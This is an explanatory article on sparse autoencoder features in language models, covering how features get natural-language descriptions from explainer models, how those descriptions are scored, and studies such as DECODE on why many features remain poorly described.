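# Dictionary features in language models that resist natural-language description

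## What dictionary features are and how they get descriptions

A dictionary feature is one entry in a long list of patterns that researchers use to break down a language model's internal activity. The list comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns to reconstruct that activity from a few entries at a time. Some entries have an obvious meaning, such as one that is strongly active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and on little else. Because there are millions of entries, too many for people to read through, researchers have other language models read texts that activate each entry and write a short description of it in ordinary words.

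Many features get descriptions that predict their activity poorly or are so vague that they would fit nearly any text. The dictionary is also incomplete, because the SAE never reconstructs the model's activity exactly, and the missing part has no feature to describe. So nobody has put some of the activity inside language models into words, and what that activity is remains an open question.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

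Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. In Gemma-2-9b, an open-weight model from Google, this vector has 3,584 numbers. In some parts of a model, each number is the output of a single unit called a neuron, and a natural plan is to work out what each neuron stands for.

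*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that no sensible label fits, because it responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that models store more underlying features (the units they supposedly compute with) than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore give each underlying feature its own direction, spread across many neurons, though these directions interfere with each other a little. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) notes that this works only if each underlying feature is rarely active. That is plausible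 for language, since few sentences concern both Korean grammar and HTTP requests.

Mixed neurons can also arise without crowding. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely situations, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron comes on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it comes on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes A with B. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make a language model's neurons fully readable, and instead used a separate tool to unmix them after training.

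### How a sparse autoencoder works

That tool is the SAE. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version, which comes down to three lines:

```
f = ReLU(E x + b)                        (encoder)
x̂ = D f + c                              (decoder)
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)      (training loss)
```

Here x is the activation. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix E, adds the offsets b, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result, f, lists how active each of the dictionary's m features is on this token, and nearly all of its entries are zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction, a column of the matrix D, by that feature's activity, then sums the results and adds the offsets c to get the reconstruction x̂.

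The loss has two parts. One is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The other is the total activity of all the features, weighted by a number λ that the researchers choose. More active features make for a better reconstruction and a larger penalty, so training settles on a compromise. (The directions need a fixed length, or some equivalent correction. Otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions.)

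For example, an activation might have two numbers, (3, 1), and a dictionary might contain the direction (1, 0). If that feature is active at strength 3, the reconstruction is (3, 0), and the remainder, (0, 1), is the reconstruction error. The squared length of the activation is 9 + 1 = 10 and that of the error is 1, so the dictionary misses 10 percent of the squared length. In real models, the reconstruction error has its own structure.

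A dictionary that also holds the direction (0, 1) can rebuild the activation exactly with two active features, at strengths 3 and 1. A dictionary with a single direction along (3, 1) can do it with one feature at strength 3.16, which lowers the penalty from 4λ to 3.16λ. If the two components always occurred together in that proportion, the loss would favour the merged entry whether or not the model treats them as separate, because the formula doesn't take into account what the model does with its activations. For this reason, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls a dictionary entry a "latent" and keeps the word "feature" for the underlying unit, although most papers use "feature" for both.

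Later SAEs change how the encoder picks its active features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps only the k largest activities on each token. One reason was that the penalty pulls every activity towards zero, including those that should be large. In the small example, it would push the strength 3 somewhat below 3. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each feature and zeroes any activity below it, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

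In every variant, researchers can adjust two main settings. The first is dictionary size, the number m of features. A larger dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately, and its features tend to be rarer and more specific. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9b over 10 million tokens of web text. About 10 percent of features were active fewer than 200 times in the dictionary with 16,000 features, compared with 30 percent in the one with 131,000. Increasing the size also wastes some features, because they stop activating altogether during training.

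The second setting is sparsity, the number of features active on a single token. Gao and colleagues found that simple word patterns predict each feature more easily when fewer features are active. Allowing more active features, up to a point, makes the dictionary better at recovering properties the researchers expected to find, such as the sentiment or language of a text. Reconstruction accuracy alone is a poor measure of a dictionary's quality. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an entry for every possible activation, but it would be uninteresting.

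### How a feature gets its description

An SAE supplies a direction and a set of activity levels. It supplies no words. Those come from a second language model, the explainer, in a procedure that OpenAI researchers devised in 2023 for single neurons and that others soon carried over to features. In the version that Paulo and colleagues built, it goes like this:

1. Run the model and its SAE over the 10 million tokens, in stretches of 256, and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
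2. For one feature, pick 40 of the activating passages and cut each down to 32 tokens.
3. Mark the active tokens in each passage with double angle brackets, and list their activity levels after it.
4. Hand the passages to the explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with instructions to state concisely what the marked words or the passages have in common.
5. Take the last line of the answer as the description.

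The prompt includes an example in which phrases such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home" are marked, and the sample answer is that the feature responds to common idioms in text with a positive sentiment. Describing a million features this way cost about 200 dollars at the time.

The description depends a good deal on which passages are used in step 2. For one feature, the passages with the highest activity led the explainer to describe the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Passages from the feature's whole range of activity also contained "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and using them improved the description by broadening it to include these cases. For another feature, the wider sample made the description worse. The strongest passages were plainly about food and leftovers, but the wider sample produced a muddled sentence about prepositions,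 articles and words of possession.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is one of the easiest features to describe. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found it in a dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern is obvious from the passages that activate it most strongly, which include a mention of a park next to the bridge, a passage about getting there before sunset, and a scrap of dialogue. To check the proposed description, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well it fitted roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations. The strong activations all fitted well, while the weaker ones tended to involve other landmarks and similar bridges. The feature is also active on pictures of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues chose this feature and a few others because they were straightforward,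 and did not present them as typical.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to inspect a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9b. Some of the features are simple, such as feature 13256, which is active on the word "state". But the researcher who opened feature 582 could find no concept in its activating passages. Three different explainers had each written a description of the feature, and the phrase "careful examination of records" summarized what the descriptions had in common. The researcher reread the passages with this phrase in mind, found several that didn't fit, and marked the descriptions as inadequate.

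Gao and colleagues print some passages that activate another feature of this sort, including a meal plan with the time 06h30, a range of dates in 1965, the timestamp of a chat message and a string of serial numbers. All of them contain digits, but that explains little about when the feature activates. The researchers used a program to build a pattern of words and symbols from a sample of the feature's activations, and the feature was active in only 6 percent of the places where the pattern predicted it would be.

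An explainer will usually produce a sentence even in such cases, because its instructions ask for one. Cunningham and colleagues list GPT-4's descriptions of the first five features in one of their dictionaries. One reads "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", and it predicts the feature's activity fairly well. Another reads "actions performed by a subject or object", which would cover most English sentences, and its predictions were slightly worse than useless. Having a description is therefore no evidence that anyone has understood the feature, so researchers need a separate step in which a scorer, also a language model, tries to predict the feature's activity from the description alone.

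### From one layer to production models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one set of 4,096 features in detail. The same year, Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with several layers.

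It was unclear at the time whether this approach would work on a model that people use. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. A perfect copy would capture 100 percent, and always guessing the average activation would capture 0. In the largest dictionary, 65 percent of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Within weeks, Gao and colleagues published a dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4 with 16 million features, of which 7 percent were dead.

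The dictionaries in general use in 2026 are smaller and made for open-weight models. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for the whole Gemma 3 family in December 2025. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, covers seven Qwen models, and He and colleagues added a set for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.

| Release | Models | Features per dictionary | Active features per token |
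|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall and colleagues) | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (He and colleagues) | Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160 |

The biggest Gemma dictionaries exist for only a few layers of each model, and on the download page for one set, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google generally recommends dictionaries with 64,000 or 256,000 features. Older releases are still in use. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests 44 dictionaries from both Gemma Scope releases, Llama Scope (a set for Llama 3.1 8B) and OpenAI's set for GPT-2, along with six from Qwen-Scope.

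### Two readings of the undescribed features

One possible explanation for a feature like 582 is that the SAE found an underlying feature that Gemma-2-9b really computes with, and the description fails because no human phrase accurately describes it. The feature would then be a sign of an alien concept, a concept that a model uses and that cannot effectively be translated into human concepts. This explanation isn't absurd on its face, because a language model learns from far more text than any person could read, and its training rewards good predictions of the next token whether or not people have words for the distinctions behind them.

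The rival reading is that the tools are at fault. Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The dictionary entry may be a blend of several ordinary things, or a fragment of one, and correspond to nothing the model uses. Or the explainer may have missed an ordinary pattern in the texts, perhaps because it lacked the right passages or because 32 tokens were too few to show the pattern. Gao and colleagues leaned toward this reading of their own dictionaries. They reported that many of the features' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning, and thought that better techniques and larger dictionaries might fix this.

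In 2023, Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description that researchers impose afterwards. They deliberately left the question open, and it underlies the disagreement. Feature 582 could be a single concept that English has no word for, or it could be pieces of several concepts that English already has words for.

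## How descriptions are scored

Researchers score a description such as "careful examination of records" in several ways, most of which measure how well a scorer can predict the feature's activity from the description. The methods reveal different mistakes, and a description can score very well on one and badly on another, so whether a feature counts as undescribed depends partly on the method used.

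### Simulation

The oldest is the simulation score. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced it for the neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Their scorer, GPT-4, reads the description and a passage, then predicts how active the neuron is on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activities a and the predicted ones p:

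```
score = average of (a − mean a)(p − mean p) / (spread of a × spread of p)
```

The average is over tokens, and the spread is the standard deviation. The score is 1 if real and predicted activity rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they are unrelated.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000 (about one in 300) had descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher. SAE features score higher than neurons, but their simulation scores are still low. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, report an average of 0.35 for features from a Gemma 2 2B dictionary.

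Simulation scores can be low partly because simulation is a hard task. Paulo and colleagues discuss a Gemma 2 9b feature whose description begins "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters". The description is correct but incomplete. The scorer also had to guess which parts of each web address the feature was active on, and the simulation score was only 0.19.

Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features token by token would cost about $18,700 with Llama 70B. Predicting all the tokens at once lowers the cost to about $3,600, but it requires token probabilities that the companies behind the leading closed models do not provide. To save money, researchers usually test each description on a few passages, some where the feature is most active and some chosen at random.

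### Detection, fuzzing and embedding

Paulo and colleagues wanted a scoring method that used less compute. They argued that if a feature is inactive on nearly every token, the main thing to predict is whether it is active at all, so a good description should work as a yes-or-no test.

In detection, the scorer reads the description and five shuffled passages, and predicts whether each passage activates the feature, answering 1 for yes and 0 for no. The main tests used 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activity distribution, and 100 inactive ones. The score is the share of correct answers, so random guessing gets about 0.5. For a dictionary of 131,000 Gemma 2 9b features, the median description scored 0.74, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and the middle half scored between 0.63 and 0.85.

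Fuzzing tests a description on individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. In some passages they do, and in others the researchers have deliberately marked the wrong ones. When the research group EleutherAI first published the method in July 2024, it put the false marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens.

One Gemma 2 9b feature scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Its description starts "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The scorer correctly accepted marks around "is needed" or "is". Without the marks, it had to judge whole passages, and the description ruled out almost none of them because most English sentences contain a verb of this kind. Detection identifies descriptions that are wrong or vague about the kind of text, while fuzzing identifies those that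 pick the wrong words within it.

Embedding scores don't involve asking the scorer anything. A small model of 400 million parameters turns the description and each passage into vectors, and researchers rank the passages by how closely their vectors align with the description's. The score is the probability that a random active passage ranks above a random inactive one, a measure known as AUROC. At about 50 dollars per 100,000 features, this is by far the cheapest method, and it is good at catching descriptions with the wrong subject matter. It is poor at anything to do with particular words. One feature is active on the word "plus" when it joins two things, and its description, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because sentences containing "plus" can be about anything. (A related score, surprisal, measures whether a description makes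 the active passages easier for a language model to predict.)

Fuzzing and simulation ranked 800 descriptions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation with simulation was 0.44 for detection and 0.28 for embedding. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages where the features were active. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60, detection at 0.59 and embedding at 0.32.

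A newer variant also tests whether a description predicts how strongly a feature activates. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, sort documents into bins by the feature's activity, from inactive to most active. The scorer guesses each document's bin from the description, and the score is the rank correlation between the guessed and true bins. This catches descriptions that fit the feature's strongest activity but don't describe its weaker activity.

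### Scores based on changing the feature

All of these scores concern when a feature is active. A description can also cover what the feature does. To test that, researchers have to change the feature's activity and look at the model's output.

Paulo and colleagues have the model continue a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature changed. A scorer then estimates how probable the description is in light of each text:

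```
S = average of [ log p(description | text with the feature changed)
                 − log p(description | ordinary text) ]
```

A high S means that the change made the model write what one would expect from the description. Scores can be compared fairly only between changes of equal strength. If researchers push hard enough along almost any direction, the model produces the same few words every time, and these are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore measure how far each change shifts the model's next-token predictions, and compare changes that shift them equally.

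Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Features whose activity was hardest to describe were, on average, slightly easier to describe by their effects. A description that seems to fit a unit's activity may also reveal little about its effects. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons against both the neurons' activity and their effects. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts the descriptions named.

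Description scores are also only weakly linked to usefulness for whole dictionaries. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by description score and by how well their features could steer the model's writing. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.30, so they agreed on roughly 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Among the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions, the correlation was about zero. A low description score is therefore not evidence that a feature is useless to the model.

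| Score | What it tests | Mistake it catches best | Mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicted activity on every token | Wrong token or wrong strength | Too broad, if most test passages are active ones |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the feature | Wrong kind of text | Wrong token in the right text |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the active ones | Wrong token | Wrong kind of text |
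| Embedding | Similarity of description and passage | Wrong subject matter | Wrong word or grammatical pattern |
| Intervention | What the model writes when the feature changes | Wrong effect | Wrong account of when it is active |

### Precision, recall and rare features

While working on the 2023 neuron study, Leo Gao found a neuron that activates at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues later reported that describing the neuron as active on every instance of "stop" gets a high simulation score, although it does not activate for bus stops or stop signs.

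Recall and precision are standard measures that separate two kinds of mistake. Recall is the share of neuron-activating texts that the description picks out. Precision is the share of the texts it picks out that activate the neuron. The description "stop" has perfect recall, because the neuron is never active without the word, but low precision, because the word also appears in many texts that don't activate the neuron. EleutherAI points out that a description can also be too narrow. For example, "'stop' after 'don't'" would have high precision but lower recall, because it would miss "can't stop".

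The simulation score did not reflect the problem because of the test passages. Suppose a feature fires only on the "stop" in "don't stop", and the test has ten passages of ten tokens each. If five passages contain "don't stop" and the other five have no "stop", a scorer that marks every "stop" makes no mistakes, and the correlation is 1. If the other five contain "bus stop" or "stop sign" instead, the scorer makes five false predictions, and the correlation falls to 0.69. Random passages rarely contain any particular word, so a small test will usually resemble the first case.

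The same problem affects detection. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1 percent of the data, and with features this rare, false alarms can outnumber correct predictions even when their rate is low.

Suppose a feature is active in 1 of every 1,000 texts, and its description lets the scorer catch 90 percent of these texts but also leads it to flag 5 percent of the rest. On a balanced test with 100 active and 100 inactive texts, the scorer gets 90 and 95 of them right, for an accuracy of 92.5 percent. In a sample of 100,000 ordinary texts, it flags 90 of the 100 active texts and 4,995 of the 99,900 inactive ones. The feature is therefore active in under 2 percent of the 5,085 texts the scorer flags.

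| Measure | Balanced test | 100,000 ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 1.8% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.12 |

Accuracy rises on the ordinary texts because the feature is inactive on nearly all of them, and a description that flagged nothing would be 99.9 percent accurate. For this reason, *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) instead reports F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when precision and recall are both high. But F1 helps only if the test has a realistic mix of texts, since on the balanced test it is still 0.92.

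A balanced test with 100 random inactive texts is too small to show that the description of a rare feature is precise, even if the scorer flags none of them. For even half of the flagged texts to be correct in this example, the rate of false alarms would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.09 percent. But if the true rate were 3 percent, the scorer would still flag none of the 100 inactive texts about one time in twenty, and at that rate only about 3 in 100 flagged texts would be correct. Some published tests use 50 or 20 inactive texts.

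Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested which measures can tell a good description from one that is too broad or too narrow. They started with labels marking the inputs that a correct description would pick out. In one test they deleted half of these labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow, and in the other they added extra labels to imitate one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs both labelled and active, divided by the number that are either). Recall by itself failed, as did AUROC, the measure behind the embedding score. Correlation, the formula behind the simulation score, also failed when they computed it on the usual mix of top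 and random inputs, so the simulation score's problem comes from the usual choice of passages rather than the formula.

Precision is easier to test by asking a model to write texts that fit the description and then checking whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI did this for 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features, with ten texts for each, and found that for a significant fraction of the descriptions, none of the texts activated the feature. Some of these failures may have been due to the writing model. The model might also write only "don't stop" and never "can't stop", so this method can miss a description's gaps. Still, the result suggests that false alarms are common in real descriptions as well as in hypothetical calculations.

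All this makes it hard to count the features that lack a good description. Tests with easy inactive texts make vague descriptions look good, so they miss some failures. But simulation can give a low score to a description that most people would accept, as it did with the web addresses.

### Descriptions that fit many features

A description can be accurate without distinguishing its feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalyses 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The experts used only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" appears on 101 features, "plural animate nouns" on 36 and "promotes singular verbs" on 25. In total, 82.1 percent of the features share their label with at least one other.

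McCann also expresses this in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits of information. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 missing, so someone who knows only the label still has to choose among about seven features (2 to the power 2.85).

An obvious objection is that two features in different layers can both be called "plural nouns" without causing confusion. The 722 features come from two models and many layers, but each SAE belongs to one place in one model, so anyone who looks up a feature knows which dictionary it came from.

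The objection has some force, since 60 of the 106 labels that the experts used more than once appear in at least two layers. But the other 46 recur within a single layer. Ten features labelled "she" all come from one site (one component of one layer), as do nine labelled "he" and nine labelled "promotes plural verb forms". Separating the two models doesn't remove the problem either. The labels supply 80.9 percent of the bits needed for Pythia and 61.8 percent for Gemma, compared with 70 percent for the pooled set.

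McCann doesn't report how many features share a label with another feature in the same dictionary, but the paper's list of the fifteen most common labels gives a rough lower limit, if each site in it is a single dictionary. The 101 "plural nouns" features occupy 18 sites. At most 17 of them could be the only one at their site, so at least 84 must share a site with another. The same calculation for all fifteen labels gives 239 features, or 33 percent of the total. The true share is then between 33 and 82.1 percent, so the problem is smaller than the headline figure suggests but still large.

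It is less clear how far this applies to other dictionaries. The fifteen most common labels all concern singular and plural or gender, so many of the labels in the sample cover the same few points of grammar, where repetition is likely. The labels are also very short, averaging three words. McCann expects machine-written descriptions to overlap even more but has not measured this. Exact repeats are presumably rarer among descriptions of ten or twenty words, though near-repeats may not be. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of machine-written descriptions could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

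The labels seem to overlap because they leave out distinctions that the experts recorded in their notes. According to the notes, some of the "plural nouns" features are active in algebra, some in scientific texts and some in several languages. English can easily express these distinctions, so the overlap is not evidence, at least for these features, of concepts that people have no words for.

Detection can't reveal this kind of overlap, because it tests one feature at a time. For example, one feature might be active on chess openings and another on chess endgames, each in 1 of every 1,000 texts, with both described as "chess". In a detection test for the openings feature, the active texts are about openings, and the inactive ones are 100 chosen at random, which are unlikely to include even one about endgames. The scorer therefore labels nearly every text correctly. The endgames feature does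 equally well, so both features score highly even though their shared description doesn't distinguish them.

McCann proves a formal version of this, which is that two features with the same description and the same on-off activity in the test must get the same detection score. The proof is almost trivial, and it covers a case in which no description of the features' activity could tell them apart anyway. The chess case, where the features differ but the test texts don't bring out the difference, is the one that matters in practice. (For something as common as plural nouns, detection would do somewhat better, because many of the random inactive texts would contain plural nouns and the scorer would flag them.)

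McCann's proposed remedy, discrimination scoring, uses the neighbours as the test:

1. For each feature, find the k features that are most often active on the same texts.
2. For each neighbour, collect pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates the feature but not the neighbour, and the other does the opposite.
3. Give the scorer the feature's description and have it estimate, for each text, the probability that the feature is active.
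4. Compute the share of pairs in which the feature's own text gets the higher probability.

The description "chess" fits openings and endgames equally well, so it would score about 0.5. "Chess openings" would score close to 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that this method takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. EleutherAI had tried a similar idea in 2024, using texts from features with similar directions as counterexamples, but its version didn't properly account for features that are active together.

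McCann also suggests dividing each detection score by the number of features that share the description, which needs almost no extra computation. This seems too crude, because a "plural nouns" feature with a detection score of 0.95 would drop to 0.009, and most of that penalty could come from features in other layers. Discrimination scoring avoids this problem if the neighbours all come from the same dictionary, but McCann proposed it without running it on real features.

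### How reliable the scores are

Researchers also average description scores over many features to compare whole dictionaries. SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for this. In its description test, called autointerp, one language model describes 1,000 random features from an SAE, and another predicts from the descriptions which texts activate each feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

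In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran this test five times on the same dictionary of 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. When Chanin used the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviation fell to 0.002, so a good part of the noise comes from which features the test picks.

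Chanin uses the standard deviation of 0.004 across five runs to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to distinguish them. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of one score. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, the calculation uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The smallest reliable difference is 2.78 × √2 × 0.004, or about 0.016. A dictionary of 16,000 features for the same layer averaged 0.820, and the gap of 0.019 between the two dictionaries is only slightly larger than this minimum.

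That makes autointerp one of the steadier tests in SAEBench, and Chanin includes it among those worth reporting by default. But a steady score does not necessarily distinguish SAEs well. Chanin trained four SAEs that deliberately differed widely in design and sparsity, and tested them repeatedly during training. The differences in their autointerp scores were only 1.8 times as large as the random movement from one checkpoint to the next. For reconstruction error, the ratio was 14.2. With four SAEs of more similar design, each trained from three different seeds, the choice of SAE accounted for only 16 percent of the variation in the score, and movement between checkpoints accounted for most of the rest. A slightly higher description score after changing one training setting is therefore very weak evidence that the change had an effect.

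In another check, Chanin shuffled the decoder so that each feature kept its pattern of activity but got a different feature's direction. This ruins the reconstruction, but the autointerp score was 0.790 both before and after, in a smaller test with 200 features. The score depends only on when features are active, which the encoder determines, so it can't show whether the model uses those directions. Even a dictionary with random weights scored 0.694.

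The most direct check would be to see whether SAEs with higher scores are closer to the model's underlying features. Nobody knows the underlying features of a real language model, so Chanin used a synthetic substitute with 16,384 known directions. A program switches some of them on, adds them up to make artificial activations, and trains SAEs on the result. Chanin could then compare each SAE's benchmark scores with how well it recovered the known directions.

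This exposed serious faults in some of the other tests. One of them, which measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading association, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The audit couldn't check autointerp this way, because the explainer and the scorer both need passages of text, and the synthetic activations come from a random number generator. The known directions also don't stand for anything that a description could name. So the audit shows how much the description score varies from run to run, but it can't show whether a higher score means that an SAE has found more of the features the model uses.

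## Why some features are described badly

A description can score badly for three reasons, and the score alone doesn't show which one applies. The explainer may have missed a pattern in the passages. The scorer may have misapplied a correct description, as it did with the web addresses. Or the feature may have no pattern that anyone can see. Only features of this last kind are candidates for alien concepts, so it matters how many of the low scores come from them.

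An explainer's mistake is easiest to show with evidence other than descriptions, such as labelled text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 sets of texts with yes-or-no labels and looked for the single feature in a Gemma-2-9B dictionary that best predicted each set's labels. For a set about Italy, this was feature 50817, whose activity separated Italian examples from the others almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989). GPT-4o had described the feature as "names of researchers and scientific authors", although the simple description "Italian" would have fit.

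Not every feature that predicts a label needs a new description, though. Feature 10555 distinguished Obama-era headlines from others with an AUROC of 0.782, but it seems to respond to strings of numbers. Kantamneni and colleagues regard this match as spurious. The feature presumably picks up some incidental difference between the two groups.

Scorers' mistakes are harder to isolate, because somebody has to read the passages and decide that the description was right all along.

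### An attempt to sort 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues built a program called DECODE for this kind of reading and applied it to the dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b that contains feature 582. For each feature, the program shows 20 activating passages, five from each quarter of the feature's activity range. It also shows three descriptions, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with fuzzing, detection and embedding scores for each. The program groups similar phrases from the descriptions so a judge can see what the explainers agree on.

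The three researchers, who had between one and three years of experience, each worked through the dictionary alone in about two hours. They did so in three stages:

1. Compare pairs of features with similar directions, and set aside the pairs that divide one concept arbitrarily.
2. For each remaining feature, decide whether the descriptions fit the passages.
3. If they don't fit, decide whether the explainers missed a pattern or the passages have none.

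At each stage, the expert labelled a few dozen cases by hand, and a classifier trained on those labels labelled the rest. The table gives the final totals and, in brackets, the number of features each expert labelled by hand.

| Category | What it means | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions fit the shared pattern | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
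| Missed syntax | The descriptions omit a surface pattern, such as a shared piece of a word | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed context | The descriptions omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Noisy activation | The passages show no coherent pattern | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

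The experts judged 45 to 51 percent of the features to be well explained and 43 to 46 percent to be noisy. They found that the explainers had missed a pattern in only 5 to 9 percent. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the dictionary, so retraining it would help but rewriting the explainers' prompts would not.

These totals are much less reliable than they look. The experts gave a final category by hand to only 88, 85 and 106 features, well under 1 percent of the dictionary. For the last two stages, the classifier used eleven numbers per feature instead of the passages. These numbers summarize the feature's description scores, the agreement between its explainers and its activity. A feature that the classifier labels noisy is therefore one whose scores and explainer agreement resemble those of the 16 to 25 features that an expert labeled noisy after reading the passages.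 The exercise was meant to check the description scores, but its results depend on those scores for most of the dictionary.

The evidence is weakest for the rare categories. Two hand labels for missed context became 731 features in one expert's totals and 590 in another's. The program also classified any feature with an average score below a cutoff as a failure, without inspection. Experts could move this cutoff, but Kim and colleagues chose its default partly to divide the features roughly evenly. That setting may partly explain the near-even split between good descriptions and failures.

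To measure accuracy, Kim and colleagues made a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. One author and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled these features separately, and the author then read the model's reasons before choosing the final label. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones.

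| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Default score thresholds, no human judgement | 0.36 |
| Each expert, hand and classifier labels together | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Each expert, hand labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Each expert, classifier labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Two experts pooled | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| All three experts pooled | 0.62 |

Even the pooled experts reached only 0.62, and this figure makes the totals look more reliable than they are. Somebody labeled every feature in the reference set by hand, so the pooled result consists entirely of hand labels and doesn't measure the classifier's work on the other 16,151 features. The classifier may do better on those than the 0.23 to 0.29 suggests, because the program picks ambiguous features for people to label. The reference set is also one person's reading, and Kim and colleagues don't present it as independent truth.

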